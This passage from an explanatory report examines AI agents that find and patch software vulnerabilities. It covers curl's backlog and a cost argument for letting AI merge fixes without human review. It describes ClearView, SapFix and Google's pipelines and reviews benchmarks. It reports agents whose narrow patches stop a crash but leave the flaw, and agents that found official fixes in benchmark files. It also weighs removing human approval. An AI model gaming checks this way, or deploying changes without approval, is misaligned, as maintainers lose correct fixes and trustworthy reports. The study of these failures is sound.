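Stenberg still thinks the reports are good, and he agrees that fixing the bugs improves curl. But 11 were still waiting when he wrote, and he noted that AI tends to find problems no user has run into. If the findings stay this minor, he expects to reconsider taking part. The project had already refused all vulnerability reports for July, which Stenberg called its "summer of bliss".

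The maintainers whom Trail of Bits quotes are much happier. One describes accurate findings with working patches that needed only "minor tweaks". Another welcomes the findings but expects to take a while to get through them. Trail of Bits chose these comments, so they don't show what a typical maintainer thinks. They fit the curl case in one respect, because several maintainers praise the engineers for understanding the project and removing bad reports first.

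Projects can also reduce the burden by asking for issues only, as Go did, or by refusing AI patches, as OSS-Fuzz's opt-out allows. Trail of Bits recommends publishing a threat model and severity criteria, along with a file named AGENTS.md that directs AI tools to them. Security documentation sharply reduced false alarms for pyca/cryptography, a Python encryption library. Someone still has to write these documents, and funding for such work is small relative to the number of projects. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four other organisations funded $12.5 million in grants in March 2026 to help maintainers sort reports and fix the flaws.

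### The argument for skipping human review

A backlog this large supports an argument for letting AI systems merge and deploy their own fixes. It has three premises:

- Attackers now exploit new flaws sooner than they used to.
- Human review is the slow step in getting a flaw repaired.
- Waiting for review costs more than occasionally deploying a bad patch.

Anthropic and OpenAI both press for faster repair, but in these programmes they leave the decision to maintainers.

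Attacks will probably get faster. Anthropic warns that models like Mythos greatly reduce the time and cost of finding and exploiting flaws, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber produced 24 Linux kernel exploits that give an ordinary user greater privileges. But attackers seem to exploit few of the flaws that these programmes find. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs it links to Anthropic, though the true number could be higher because some attacks go unnoticed and others may come later. Even so, fixing flaws quickly appears to matter a great deal for a few of them and much less for the rest.

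US government policy makes the same distinction. In June 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and defer lower-risk ones. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that CISA linked the directive to the number of flaws AI is finding and the speed of attacks. Digital Watch's *CISA updates vulnerability remediation rules* lists its four criteria:

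- whether the affected system is exposed
- whether CISA's catalogue lists the flaw as one that attackers have already exploited
- whether an attacker can automate the exploit
- how much damage a successful attack would probably do

An overflow that attackers are already exploiting in a public web server would rank near the top, while most of curl's 45 reports would rank near the bottom. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the directive covers the systems of civilian executive-branch agencies. It therefore presses agencies to install updates but sets no deadline for the volunteers who write them.

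The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to remedy vulnerabilities "without delay", including through security updates, and its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. It also requires regular security tests and reviews, so urgency is not a reason to stop checking. A manufacturer that fixes a flaw in an open-source component must share the fix with whoever maintains it, which could give maintainers still more patches to read.

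The claim that review is the slow step conflates checking whether findings are real with reviewing patches. Anthropic describes the first as its bottleneck, and it happens before anyone reviews a patch. Patch the Planet's figures also suggest that patch review is not the main delay, with 1,376 confirmed issues waiting for a patch and only 207 patches waiting for a maintainer. Letting the tool merge its own patches would clear the smaller queue. But if AI wrote the missing patches, up to 1,583 would be waiting for maintainers, and reviewing them could become the main obstacle.

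Delays also occur after a fix is merged. Tenable, a security company, cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Merging fixes to an open-source library faster could make matters worse if users don't upgrade faster too, because the public patch shows attackers where the flaw is.

The cost of waiting depends on four quantities. Let *r* be the chance that attackers exploit the flaw while the patch is in review, and *L* the damage they would do. Let *w* be the chance that the patch has a fault that review would catch, and *B* the damage from deploying it. Skipping review pays off only if

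*r* × *L* > *w* × *B*

In Team Atlanta's 2026 test, about a fifth of the best combination's passing patches were wrong. If reviewers would catch all of them, *w* is 0.2. VulnCheck found two exploited flaws in 442, which puts *r* at about 0.45%. Skipping review would then make sense only if an attack did at least about 44 times as much damage as a bad patch. These inputs are rough. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes and reviewers miss some, which would lower *w*. VulnCheck's figure may miss some attacks, but it covers months rather than the few days a review might take.

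The result reverses for a flaw that attackers are already using widely. If *r* is close to 1 and *w* is 0.2, skipping review is worthwhile even if a bad patch would do up to five times as much damage as the attack. A bad patch is also likely to do less damage on a company's own servers, where it can be rolled back, than in a published library. The argument for skipping review is therefore much stronger for a narrow emergency fix on those servers than for thousands of minor findings in shared code.

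Maintainers can also respond to an emergency without giving up review. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) says curl brought its next release forward by a few weeks, to 14 October, because of one significant flaw. The project planned to fix 21 less serious flaws in the same release.

Developers can also reduce the amount of code that attackers can reach, which lowers the risk from flaws nobody has found yet. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes an example in OpenSSH, the widely used remote-access software. Claude found that people who hadn't logged in could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was off by default. OpenSSH's developers blocked that access in version 10.6.

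## Fixes applied inside live systems: ClearView, SapFix and Google's services

ClearView, a research system from 2009, applied emergency patches to running programs without human approval and removed the ones that did harm. It used no language model and responded to only two kinds of failure. Facebook and Google have since built repair tools for a much wider range of bugs in their own products, and both companies say engineers review changes to source code.

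### How ClearView learned what was normal

*Automatically patching errors in deployed software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) describes ClearView, which repairs Windows programs without their source code. It works on the compiled machine instructions, so a company could use it on software bought from someone else. The following function, written in C for readability, has a flaw that suits ClearView's method.

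```c
/* Copies a message into a block of 256 bytes. */
void store(char *block, const char *message, int length) {
    if (length <= 256)
        memcpy(block, message, length);
}
```

The check stops long messages but not negative lengths. If an attacker sends a length of −1, the function accepts it because −1 is less than 256. The copying function `memcpy` then interprets −1 as an enormous positive number and writes far past the end of the block. ClearView would deal with this in five stages:

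1. **Learning.** It observes the program in normal use and records properties that always hold, called invariants. Suppose every message so far has had between 1 and 200 characters. One invariant would be that `length` is at least 1 when the copy begins.
2. **Monitoring.** One monitor detects writes outside a block of heap memory, and another detects jumps to code that the program should not run. Here the first monitor stops the program.
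3. **Finding the broken invariant.** ClearView adds checks near the point of failure. They repair nothing, but when the attack comes again they show that `length` was −1.
4. **Generating repairs.** One candidate patch might set `length` to 1 whenever it is lower. Another might skip the copy.
5. **Choosing a repair.** ClearView installs a candidate and keeps observing. It ranks each patch by whether the program fails or crashes with that patch in place, and runs the one with the highest rank.

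The first few attacks still shut the program down, because ClearView needs to detect the failure several times. But computers that run the same program can share their results, so attacks on a few machines produce a patch for all of them. ClearView can apply the patch without a restart because it builds on a commercial product that runs every program from a store of code under its control, which lets it swap instructions in and out.

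The example also shows how a learned rule can be wrong. An empty message has a valid length of 0, but nobody sent one during the learning stage, so the first candidate patch would change that 0 to 1 and copy a stray byte. ClearView infers its invariants from what the program has done so far, which may be narrower than what its author intended. Longer observation helps, and ordinary messages would pass through unchanged because a patch acts only when its invariant fails.

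### Ten attacks on Firefox

DARPA hired a company called Sparta to test ClearView with a red team, a group that plays the attacker. ClearView protected a set of computers running the Firefox browser. The red team wrote ten exploits that tried to make Firefox run injected code, and used them repeatedly.

ClearView blocked all ten exploits with a monitor that shut Firefox down before the injected code could run, which kept the attacker out but left the user without a browser. For seven of the exploits, ClearView also produced a patch that kept Firefox working through the attack. It patched two more after changes to its configuration and could only block the last one. Perkins and colleagues report that maintainers take an average of 28 days to develop and distribute a fix for this kind of error.

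The red team also tried to make ClearView adopt a harmful patch and to make it apply patches when there was no attack, but failed at both. Some candidate patches crashed the browser, but ClearView discarded them. The red team found no legitimate input that the final patched version of Firefox handled wrongly.

Attacks by a hostile outside team are better evidence than the builders' own tests would be. Still, ten exploits is a small sample, and all used a type of attack the monitors could detect. An attack that makes a program hand over another customer's records, without any bad write or jump, would not have triggered ClearView. Surviving an attack also doesn't show that a patch is correct. A later analysis found at least four of the nine patches correct, so up to five may have kept Firefox running without properly fixing the flaw.

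ClearView was allowed to change running software, as were the machines in DARPA's 2016 contest, although the evidence for ClearView comes from an exercise and not from public use. A central console controlled which patches each computer applied, so an operator could presumably have withdrawn a patch, but only after it had taken effect. Perkins and colleagues did not expect the patches to replace a proper repair. ClearView also gave maintainers the location of the failure, the broken invariant and the results of each patch, to help them correct the source code later.

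### SapFix and the engineer's approval

Facebook announced SapFix in September 2018 (SiliconANGLE, 2018). It started a repair when Sapienz, Facebook's automated testing tool, crashed one of the company's Android apps. SapFix repaired crashes in general, many of which have nothing to do with security. The line of Java code below is an invented example.

```java
String name = message.getSender().getName();
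```

If the sender has deleted their account, `getSender()` may return nothing, and the app crashes when it tries to read the sender's name. The crash annoys the user but is of little use to an attacker.

SapFix had three ways to write a fix. For a simple bug, it could revert all or part of the change that introduced the crash. For a harder one, it used templates that Getafix, another Facebook tool, had learned from engineers' earlier fixes. Engineers also used Getafix for bugs that static analysis had found. If no template worked, SapFix made small changes, called mutations, to the crashing code until one stopped the crash.

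In the example, a template might add a check that skips any message without a sender. The app would stop crashing, but the user would no longer see the message. Showing it under the name "Deleted user" would probably be better, but both fixes would pass a test that only checks for crashes.

SapFix therefore generated several fixes for each bug and tested them for compilation errors and new crashes. It then sent them to an engineer, who decided whether to use one. Facebook's engineers said that SapFix "can't implement its own proposed fixes". This gave it less authority than ClearView, which was nine years older.

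The results Facebook announced were modest. Since testing began that August, SapFix had produced patches that engineers accepted and Facebook put into production. Facebook believed this was the first time a machine-generated fix, with end-to-end automated testing and repair, had gone into a codebase of that size. SapFix was still in development and handled far fewer bugs than Sapienz, which produced hundreds of reports a month. Developers fixed the problem in about three quarters of the Sapienz reports, but that figure measures how useful the reports were, not how often SapFix's patches were right.

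### Google's pipeline for source code

Google now uses language-model agents for a similar process inside the company. Betz and Shah (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, set out four steps, each with its own agent:

1. Reproduce the crash in a sandbox.
2. Trace the path through the program that leads to the failure.
3. Write a fix.
4. Recompile the code and run the tests.

Only a fix that passes the last step goes to a human reviewer. The steps run in a similar order to CodeMender's and have the same weakness, because the tests show only that a patch is plausible.

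Google also filters the findings that go into this pipeline. Betz and Shah report that when AI tools scanned code without much direction, fewer than 7% of the flaws they flagged were real. Google's scanning system, Mantis, first summarises the code file by file and directory by directory so its agents can pick out the risky parts. Other agents then remove duplicates and false alarms, and a sandbox runs a proof of concept before developers hear about a flaw.

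When a job ends, another agent reads the logs and any comments from people, and saves the approaches that worked so that future agents can use them. Betz and Shah write that this has raised the success rate of fixes, but they give no figures. However, if a reviewer accepts a patch that merely hides a flaw, the agent may save that approach and future agents may repeat it.

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes automating discovery, triage and patching for the Chrome browser to release updates faster. One agent writes several candidate patches and a second picks the best. A third writes tests to check the fix on every platform Chrome supports before a person reviews it, according to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*. Google's bug-finding tools also examine all code changes to Chrome every 24 hours. In May they stopped more than 20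 vulnerabilities from reaching production, including a critical one.

The figures for Google's infrastructure are larger. *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* (Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, 2026) reports that scanning every change across hundreds of millions of lines of code keeps out hundreds of vulnerabilities a month. Like the Chrome figure, this counts flaws Google caught before the code reached users. Neither figure measures repairs to live software or how many of the agents' patches were wrong.

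### In the loop or on the loop

Google's descriptions leave some doubt about how closely people supervise the patching. Its July 2026 white paper, *Combating AI-driven threats*, describes "24/7 autonomous patching workflows" that keep human review, but also "human-on-the-loop operations", in which agents work independently while people supervise at a high level.

With a person *in* the loop, a system can apply a patch only after someone approves it, whereas with a person *on* the loop, it can go ahead unless someone steps in. The white paper doesn't specify which arrangement applies to an individual patch. Betz and Shah write that every fix for source code goes to a reviewer. The two accounts could both be accurate if a person approves the change to the code and agents then install the updated software across Google's machines, but Google has not confirmed this.

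Even less is public about Project Fortify, which ODSC's *AI-Assisted Patching Lessons From Google's Project Fortify* connects with AI-assisted patching. Google doesn't appear to have published an account of it, so it is unclear what the project may change or who approves its work. ODSC's advice on judging a patch is still useful. It recommends running a test that exposes the flaw in the deployed version, then running the same test on the proposed fix. It adds that this test isn't enough, because a patch can fix the flaw but cause an outage by also blocking legitimate requests.

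### Correcting settings in production

Google also has a system that changes the configuration of software already in production, but not its source code. Configuration means the settings that control how a program or server runs, such as who may open a folder or which network connections a server accepts. These settings tend to drift from the company's rules over time. For example, an engineer might make a folder of invoices public so that a partner can download one file, then forget to make the folder private again.

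Betz and Shah explain that Google turned its catalogue of security standards into instruction files for agents. The system continuously checks production against those standards, and a violation automatically triggers a repair by an agent. They do not say whether a person approves the repair before it takes effect. If nobody does, this is the clearest current example of an AI system with write authority over a live service.

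Correcting a setting is usually easier than correcting code. Someone has already written down that invoices must be private, so the agent doesn't have to work out what the author intended. It can check the result by rereading the setting, and an operator can change it back in seconds. A patch to source code has to add new behaviour that no written rule fully defines.

Changing a setting can still cause serious trouble. If the partner's billing system relies on the public folder, making the folder private will stop the partner's downloads. A wrong firewall rule can cut off an entire service.

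Consultants at Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, advise customers to be cautious about using AI to contain attackers, a task related to correcting configuration drift. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, recommends that automated responses to an attack use fixed, auditable procedures that staff have tested in advance. AI may speed up the sorting of alerts and recommend a policy, but it should not improvise the action. Applied to the invoices, this advice would let an agent notice the public folder and start a prepared script that makes it private, but not write new commands.

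### No documented case of an unapproved source fix

None of the accounts discussed so far of tools from GitHub, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic documents a 2025 or 2026 case in which an AI-written source fix entered a main branch or production without a person approving it first. Such cases may well exist, since a company whose scripts merge patches automatically has little reason to announce it.

The patches in Google Cloud's platform come from CodeMender, which leaves approval to developers, as Help Net Security reported. Some press coverage suggests that the products act without approval. The Decoder's *Google Cloud responds to AI-accelerated cyberattacks with a platform* asks how companies will deal with mistakes "when the system changes live code on its own". Its point that nobody outside Google knows how reliable the patches are in production is better supported.

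According to Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026), Google's November update to CodeMender added human checks before the tool writes local files or runs commands. It also lets customers simulate attacks in an isolated virtual machine. CodeMender is still in preview. An executive at Thales, a French defence and technology company that has evaluated it, said the tool could cut the time to discover vulnerabilities by more than 95%, while people still oversee validation and repair.

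### Staged rollout and what it catches

A company can limit the damage from a bad patch, whoever approved it, with a staged rollout, which sends a small share of traffic to the new version first. Operators compare errors and response times in the two versions and roll the patch back if the new one does worse. Google's white paper describes software that automatically detects when a new patch has degraded a service and reverses the patch.

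The method works well for common, visible faults. Suppose a service receives a million requests an hour and the patched version handles 1% of them, or 10,000. A patch that makes one in 100 of those requests fail will produce about 100 errors in the first hour, which is hard to miss, and at most 1% of users will have encountered the fault.

Rare faults are much harder to catch. If the patch fails on one request in 100,000, the expected number of errors in that first hour is 0.1. The chance of seeing even one is

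1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

The operators would therefore probably extend the patch to everyone, and it would then cause about ten failures an hour. A longer first stage would help, but at 1% of traffic it would take about 30 hours to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error, which the operators could easily mistake for one of the usual background failures. If the patch is an urgent security fix, 99% of the traffic would also stay on the vulnerable version for those 30 hours.

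Some faults produce no error. The table shows what operators would see after different bad patches, including two for `greet`, the function that copies a name into a 64-byte buffer.

| Fault in the patch | What monitoring shows | What rollback does |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes on ordinary requests | Errors rise within minutes | Restores the service |
| Doubles the time each request takes | Response times rise | Restores the speed |
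| Rejects valid names of 63 characters | A few more errors, perhaps too few to notice | Restores those names, and the overflow |
| Blocks only the 100-letter name from the original crash | Nothing, until someone sends another long name | Nothing useful, as the old version is vulnerable too |
| Shortens long names before saving them | Nothing, because every request succeeds | Stops further damage but leaves the shortened names |

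In the last case, restoring the old program does not bring back the missing letters. Someone would have to recover them from a backup, which won't contain the names of people who signed up after it was made. The longer the fault goes unnoticed, the more records need repair.

In finding flaws, Czarniak distinguishes crashes, which give a clear yes-or-no signal, from flaws in authorisation (the rules about who may see or do what), which usually don't, because recognising them requires knowing what the business intended. The same distinction applies to monitoring patches. If a patch accidentally lets one customer open another's invoices, the server returns the invoices promptly and without errors, so the service looks healthy on the operators' charts.

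ClearView's method of choosing patches has the same limit. It ranked patches by crashes and by failures that its monitors detected. The ranking ignored all other visible errors, such as a wrong result on the screen, which Perkins and colleagues call "anomalies". The red team looked for these errors in Firefox by hand.

Rollback also reopens the flaw, so an automatic system can do harm by withdrawing a good patch, as one did in the 2016 contest. An attacker might also trigger a rollback. If an unusual request slows the patched version, flooding the service with that request could cause the monitoring software to restore the vulnerable version. Operators can reduce this risk by switching off the affected feature when a security patch causes problems, or by having a person decide whether to restore the old version.

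## Stopping the crash versus fixing the flaw: PatchBench and the maintainers' tests

Monitoring a service after release catches few bad security patches, because many of them cause no visible errors. Most protection therefore has to come from checks before release, but an automated check shows only that the patched program behaved acceptably on the inputs tested. Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how much such checks miss. In both, the best AI agents stopped at least 90% of the crashes but passed stricter tests on only about 60% of the flaws.

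### What a passing check shows

The table ranks six checks roughly from weakest to strongest. For each check, the last column describes a bad patch to `greet` that could still pass. `greet` is the function that copies a name into a 64-byte buffer.

| Check | What a pass shows | Bad patch that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| The program compiles | The edited code is valid C | One that leaves the overflow untouched |
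| The proof of concept no longer works | The known attack fails | One that blocks only 100-letter names |
| Existing tests pass | Features the project already tested still work | One that rejects 63-character names, if no test uses one |
| New fuzzing finds nothing | None of the generated inputs caused a crash | One that rejects 63-character names, since an error message is not a crash |
| Behaviour matches a trusted fix | Both versions gave the same results on the inputs tried | One that mishandles a name nobody tried |
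| The maintainers' tests for the fix pass | The program does what the maintainers wanted in the cases they wrote down | One that fails in a case they left out |

The order is approximate because the checks detect different faults. Fuzzing mainly finds crashes, while existing tests mainly find broken features. The vulnerable program usually passed the existing tests, so a patch that changes nothing would also pass them.

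The last two checks are rarely available for a new flaw because they need a trusted fix or tests written for one. Researchers can use them on old flaws that maintainers have already repaired.

Rerunning the proof of concept is a poor way to check a patch. *CodeMechanic* (2026), which describes a repair system of that name, includes a manual review of 51 patches that had passed this check. Seventeen broke something the program was supposed to do, 17 stopped the reported memory error but left related problems that the developers had fixed, and 17 matched the developers' repair.

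A stronger method is to attack the patch. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that attacks every accepted patch and revises the patch if an attack succeeds. Across 101 known vulnerabilities, the attacks got past accepted patches in 41% of runs. Revising the patches raised the system's score from 0.781 to 0.847 on security tests held back for the final evaluation. But a failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would succeed. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) warns that a patch can pass the crash replay, the project's tests and fuzzing while the flaw stays reachable by another route. Expert review is usually more reliable, but it takes too much labour to cover today's backlogs.

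### AutoPatchBench and the comparison with a human repair

AutoPatchBench, which Meta released in April 2025, was an early attempt at stronger checks. It contains 136 C and C++ flaws found by fuzzing, each with a human repair. After checking that a patch stopped the crash, Meta fuzzed the patched program for ten minutes. It then ran the patched and human-repaired versions on the same inputs and compared their internal values, such as function arguments and results. On the 113 simpler flaws, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate fell from 61.1% to 5.3% under these checks.

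Among the 44 patches that Meta's experts reviewed by hand, the comparison rejected 32 of the 39 bad ones and none of the five good ones. A company that merged all 12 patches that passed would have merged seven bad ones.

The comparison also had gaps. If both versions ran out of time, Meta counted their behaviour as the same. *PATCHBENCH*, a 2026 paper by Shen, Li and colleagues at the University of Maryland, adds two criticisms. Meta's fuzzing explored the whole program, so it rarely produced new inputs that triggered the flaw being patched. Comparing internal values can also reject a good patch, because two programs can reach the same result in different ways. This didn't happen in Meta's sample, but the sample included only five good patches.

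### Why a score of 97.3% may mean little

Shen and colleagues began with SEC-bench, an older benchmark of 300 real C and C++ flaws that counts a patch as successful if the original crash stops. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the GPT-5.6 Sol model, passed 97.3% of the tasks for at most $5 each. The researchers doubted that the agent was that good at repair.

Shen and colleagues suspected that some of the patches came from memory, since the flaws and their fixes are public and a model may have seen them in training. To test this, they wrote software that scores how similar two patches are, ignoring superficial differences such as comments. About 25% of patches from three agents were very similar to the developers' own, compared with 11% when the same models received only the faulty code and had no tools.

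This suggests that the models remembered the fixes, but doesn't show it. The researchers validated the score against human judgements of similarity, and two programmers who understood the overflow in `greet` could write nearly identical patches. Agents may also reach the developers' solution more often because they can read the whole project and so understand the code better. Shen and colleagues think the extra context may help models recall fixes, but acknowledge that they can't check this without the training data.

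They also doubted the check itself, and the evidence for that doubt is stronger. One SEC-bench task comes from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which another part of mruby carries out. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a single list. In one kind of call, it miscounted and left 15 arguments unpacked. The part running the instructions then treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and read memory it shouldn't have.

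The developers corrected the count in the compiler. The agent instead added a check where the crash occurred to confirm that the value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but similar calls elsewhere still caused the bad read. If the first argument was a list, it would pass the new check, and the program would use it as if it held all the arguments and give a wrong answer without any error.

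The agent often edited code near the crash. In 92 SEC-bench tasks, the developers had repaired code outside the chain of function calls in the crash report. But 64% of the agent's patches for those tasks stopped the crash by changing a function in that chain.

### How PatchBench makes old flaws new

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to address both problems. It has 213 tasks from 32 projects, which they prepared in four steps:

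1. They chose flaws whose known repair was outside the chain of calls in the crash report.
2. They moved each flaw into the newest version of the project that would accept it, by applying the developers' patch in reverse.
3. They rewrote the code around it, for example by renaming variables and restructuring loops, so that the old patch no longer fitted.
4. They checked each reference repair by hand and removed unrelated changes.

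The fourth step was necessary because published fixes can be wrong too. For one flaw in the graphics library Skia, the recorded fix changed how the fuzzer's input was read. The file that had triggered the crash no longer did, but the overflow was still there.

To grade a patch, the researchers first fuzz the vulnerable program for ten minutes, following the path of the original crash and then branching off. This adds a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw. They then fuzz the program more generally for another ten minutes, which adds a median of four. A patch must stop all of these crashes as well as the original. On harmless inputs, it must also produce the same final output as the reference repair and cause no new memory errors. Finally, it must pass the project's tests.

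The table shows five of the 11 agents the researchers tested. OpenHands is an open-source agent that can run different models. Atlantis is Team Atlanta's contest system, which the researchers ran with newer models and a larger budget.

| Agent and model | Stops the original crash | Stops all the crashes | Also keeps the right behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
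| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, newer models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Across all 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash and 45.3% passed all the checks. Judging patches only by whether they stopped the crash also ranked agents wrongly. GPT-5 stopped far more crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but produced slightly fewer patches that passed all the checks.

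On PatchBench, almost none of the patches resembled the developers' originals, yet Codex still stopped 97.2% of the crashes, about the same share as on SEC-bench. Codex therefore probably didn't need remembered fixes to score well there. SEC-bench's weak check explains much more of that score than memory does, although memory could matter more on a benchmark with stricter grading.

Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Under the original limits, 67 of the 213 tasks were not solved by any agent.

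Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check. In 41 of them, it added a narrow check near the crash, but the flaw could still be triggered in other ways. Other agents did more damage by changing what the software did. Claude Code stopped an overflow in assimp, a library for 3D models, but changed the number of faces in the finished model. Another agent fixed an overflow in nDPI, which analyses network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

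Eighteen of the 81 patches failed only the comparison of final outputs. The researchers read all 18 and judged every one wrong, so this check doesn't seem to have rejected good patches merely for being different. But about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the flaw in place, which would bring the agent's true success rate down to about 55%. PatchBench deliberately uses flaws that are hard to trace, so agents may do better on a typical project's backlog.

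### Tests that maintainers wrote for the real fix

Le, Shi and Xing (2026) of Northwestern University used a different standard in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. They collected 112 old security bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. When maintainers fix a bug, they often add tests for how the repaired program should behave. The researchers hid those tests from the agents and ran them on the finished patches.

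One bug was in PHP's `range` function, which makes a list of values between two endpoints. PHP gives each data type an internal number, and `range` added the numbers for its two inputs to check whether both were text. The total for a decimal number and an array was high enough to pass this check, so `range(9.9, [])` made PHP read a non-text input as text and crash.

The maintainers replaced the addition with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch would report an error unless both inputs were text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP is supposed to accept `range(9.9, '0')` by turning the text `'0'` into a number, and the defensive patch rejects it. The defensive patch fails only the test that came with the maintainers' fix.

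Le and colleagues gave three Claude models the bug report and instructions for building and testing each project, but not the proof of concept.

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes existing tests | Passes the maintainers' tests for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

The existing tests barely distinguish the models. From the oldest model to the newest, the share of fixes that stopped the crash rose by 12.5 percentage points, while the share that passed the maintainers' tests rose by 16.9. These figures don't support Le and colleagues' conclusion that models are getting better at stopping crashes much faster than at satisfying maintainers. The gap between the two shares is still large, at 29.5 points for Opus 4.7.

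### What happens if a stopped crash is enough to merge

Suppose a company lets a system like this merge its own patch whenever the crash stops. At Opus 4.7's success rates, the system would merge patches for about 90 of every 100 bugs. About 61 of those patches would pass the maintainers' tests and about 29, almost one in three, would fail. The company would know that the ten bugs without merged patches still needed fixing, but it would have marked the 29 whose patches failed the tests as repaired.

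Also requiring patches to pass the project's existing tests would help only a little. Opus 4.7's patches failed those tests on six of the 112 bugs. Even if all six were among the 33 bugs where its patch stopped the crash but failed the maintainers' tests, bad patches for the other 27, or about 24% of all the bugs, would still pass both checks.

A patch that hides the crash but breaks part of a feature can be better than no fix. If attackers were already exploiting the `range` bug, an operator might reasonably accept the defensive patch for a day and lose a few unusual calls. Le and colleagues call such a patch "strictly worse than no fix at all" because it gives false assurance, but the harm comes from treating the emergency patch as the final repair.

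The calculation is only a rough guide to other projects. The researchers included only bugs whose fixes came with tests, from projects that built and ran their tests in under half an hour, so well-maintained software is probably overrepresented. They also ran each model only once, and some of the fixes may have been in the models' training data.

### Published answers and building instructions

An agent doesn't need to remember a fix if it can look it up. Le and colleagues describe three cases in which Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, found the published answer:

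- With web search on, it fetched the real fix for a Go compression package within four tool calls of reading the bug report.
- With the project's full history available, it found an earlier related fix for an HTML-cleaning package and copied the approach almost line for line.
- With access to the benchmark's own files, it read the location of the official patch for a PHP bug and made identical edits.

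The researchers had changed the set-up to allow these shortcuts, which their main experiments blocked. A good developer would search the history too, but doing so spoils a benchmark because a newly discovered flaw has no published fix to find.

Benchmarks can understate an agent's ability too. In one case, Claude Code correctly repaired Fiber, a Go web framework, and updated a test to cover the change. The maintainers had edited the same lines for their new test, so the grading software couldn't install their version and recorded a failure. The researchers now restore the affected test files before grading.

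Small differences in instructions also affect scores. When Le and colleagues told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the C and C++ projects, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%. That gain was five of 25 bugs in a single run. Across all three groups of languages, the share rose only from 74.1% to 77.7%, probably because Go and Rust projects nearly all build the same way. The share of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose from 41.1% to 43.8%.

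A proof of concept can have a similar effect. When Sonnet 4.0 was given one written as readable Go code, it stopped 95.2% of the Go crashes instead of 69.4%, but its score on the maintainers' tests rose by only 6.5 points. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* therefore advises buyers to ask vendors what their agent was given, whether it could reach the internet and whether its score includes maintainers' tests.

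### When strict tests reject good fixes

A patch that fails the maintainers' tests may still be correct, because maintainers write those tests for their own fix and may require a detail that another good fix would handle differently. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give an example from Django, a web framework. A date form crashed on enormous numbers, and the bug report didn't specify what it should return instead. The test accepts only the text `0-0-0`, so a fix that returns what the user typed, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would fail.

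Aggarwal and Hu had two language models look for such tests in two widely used collections of ordinary bugs. The models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. One of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, then loosened the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified, and 61% of 2,186 patches that had failed now passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because loosening a test can also let bad patches through.

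Researchers who write stricter tests face the same problem. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that in 53 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, its strengthened tests depended on details of the original fix until the researchers corrected them.

Some of the 29 failed patches in the merge calculation may therefore be good. Neither study of strict tests covered security bugs, so we can't use them to estimate how many. Even if 61% of the 29 were valid alternatives, 11 or 12 bad patches would be merged for every 100 bugs. That rate is probably too high here, because it comes only from tasks with tests already flagged as too strict. The PHP test, at least, is fair, because PHP's documentation allows the call that the defensive patch rejects.

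Human reviewers would not settle every case either. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes an experiment in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers assigned to each. All five agreed on only 62.4% of the patches. The developers weren't the projects' maintainers, who would have known more about the intended behaviour.

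Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, tried to make their checks neither too lenient nor too strict. They planted flaws in real projects and had AI judges and people review the grading. They replaced checks that assumed one design with tests of behaviour, and added another attack where a check accepted an incomplete repair. Agents had to find the flaws as well as fix them, without a crash report. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, repairing 67.1% of the 250 tasks on average per attempt, compared with 64.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The tasks differ too much from PatchBench's for a comparison of scores to show how far models have improved.

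Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded at least once on 79.2% of tasks when given four attempts at each. Extra attempts are affordable, at $1.85 each for that model and four cents for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which averaged 57.6%. But a company repairing a new flaw would have to work out which of the four patches was right without the benchmark's hidden tests.

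## The 1Password study of 6,080 patches and the dispute over it

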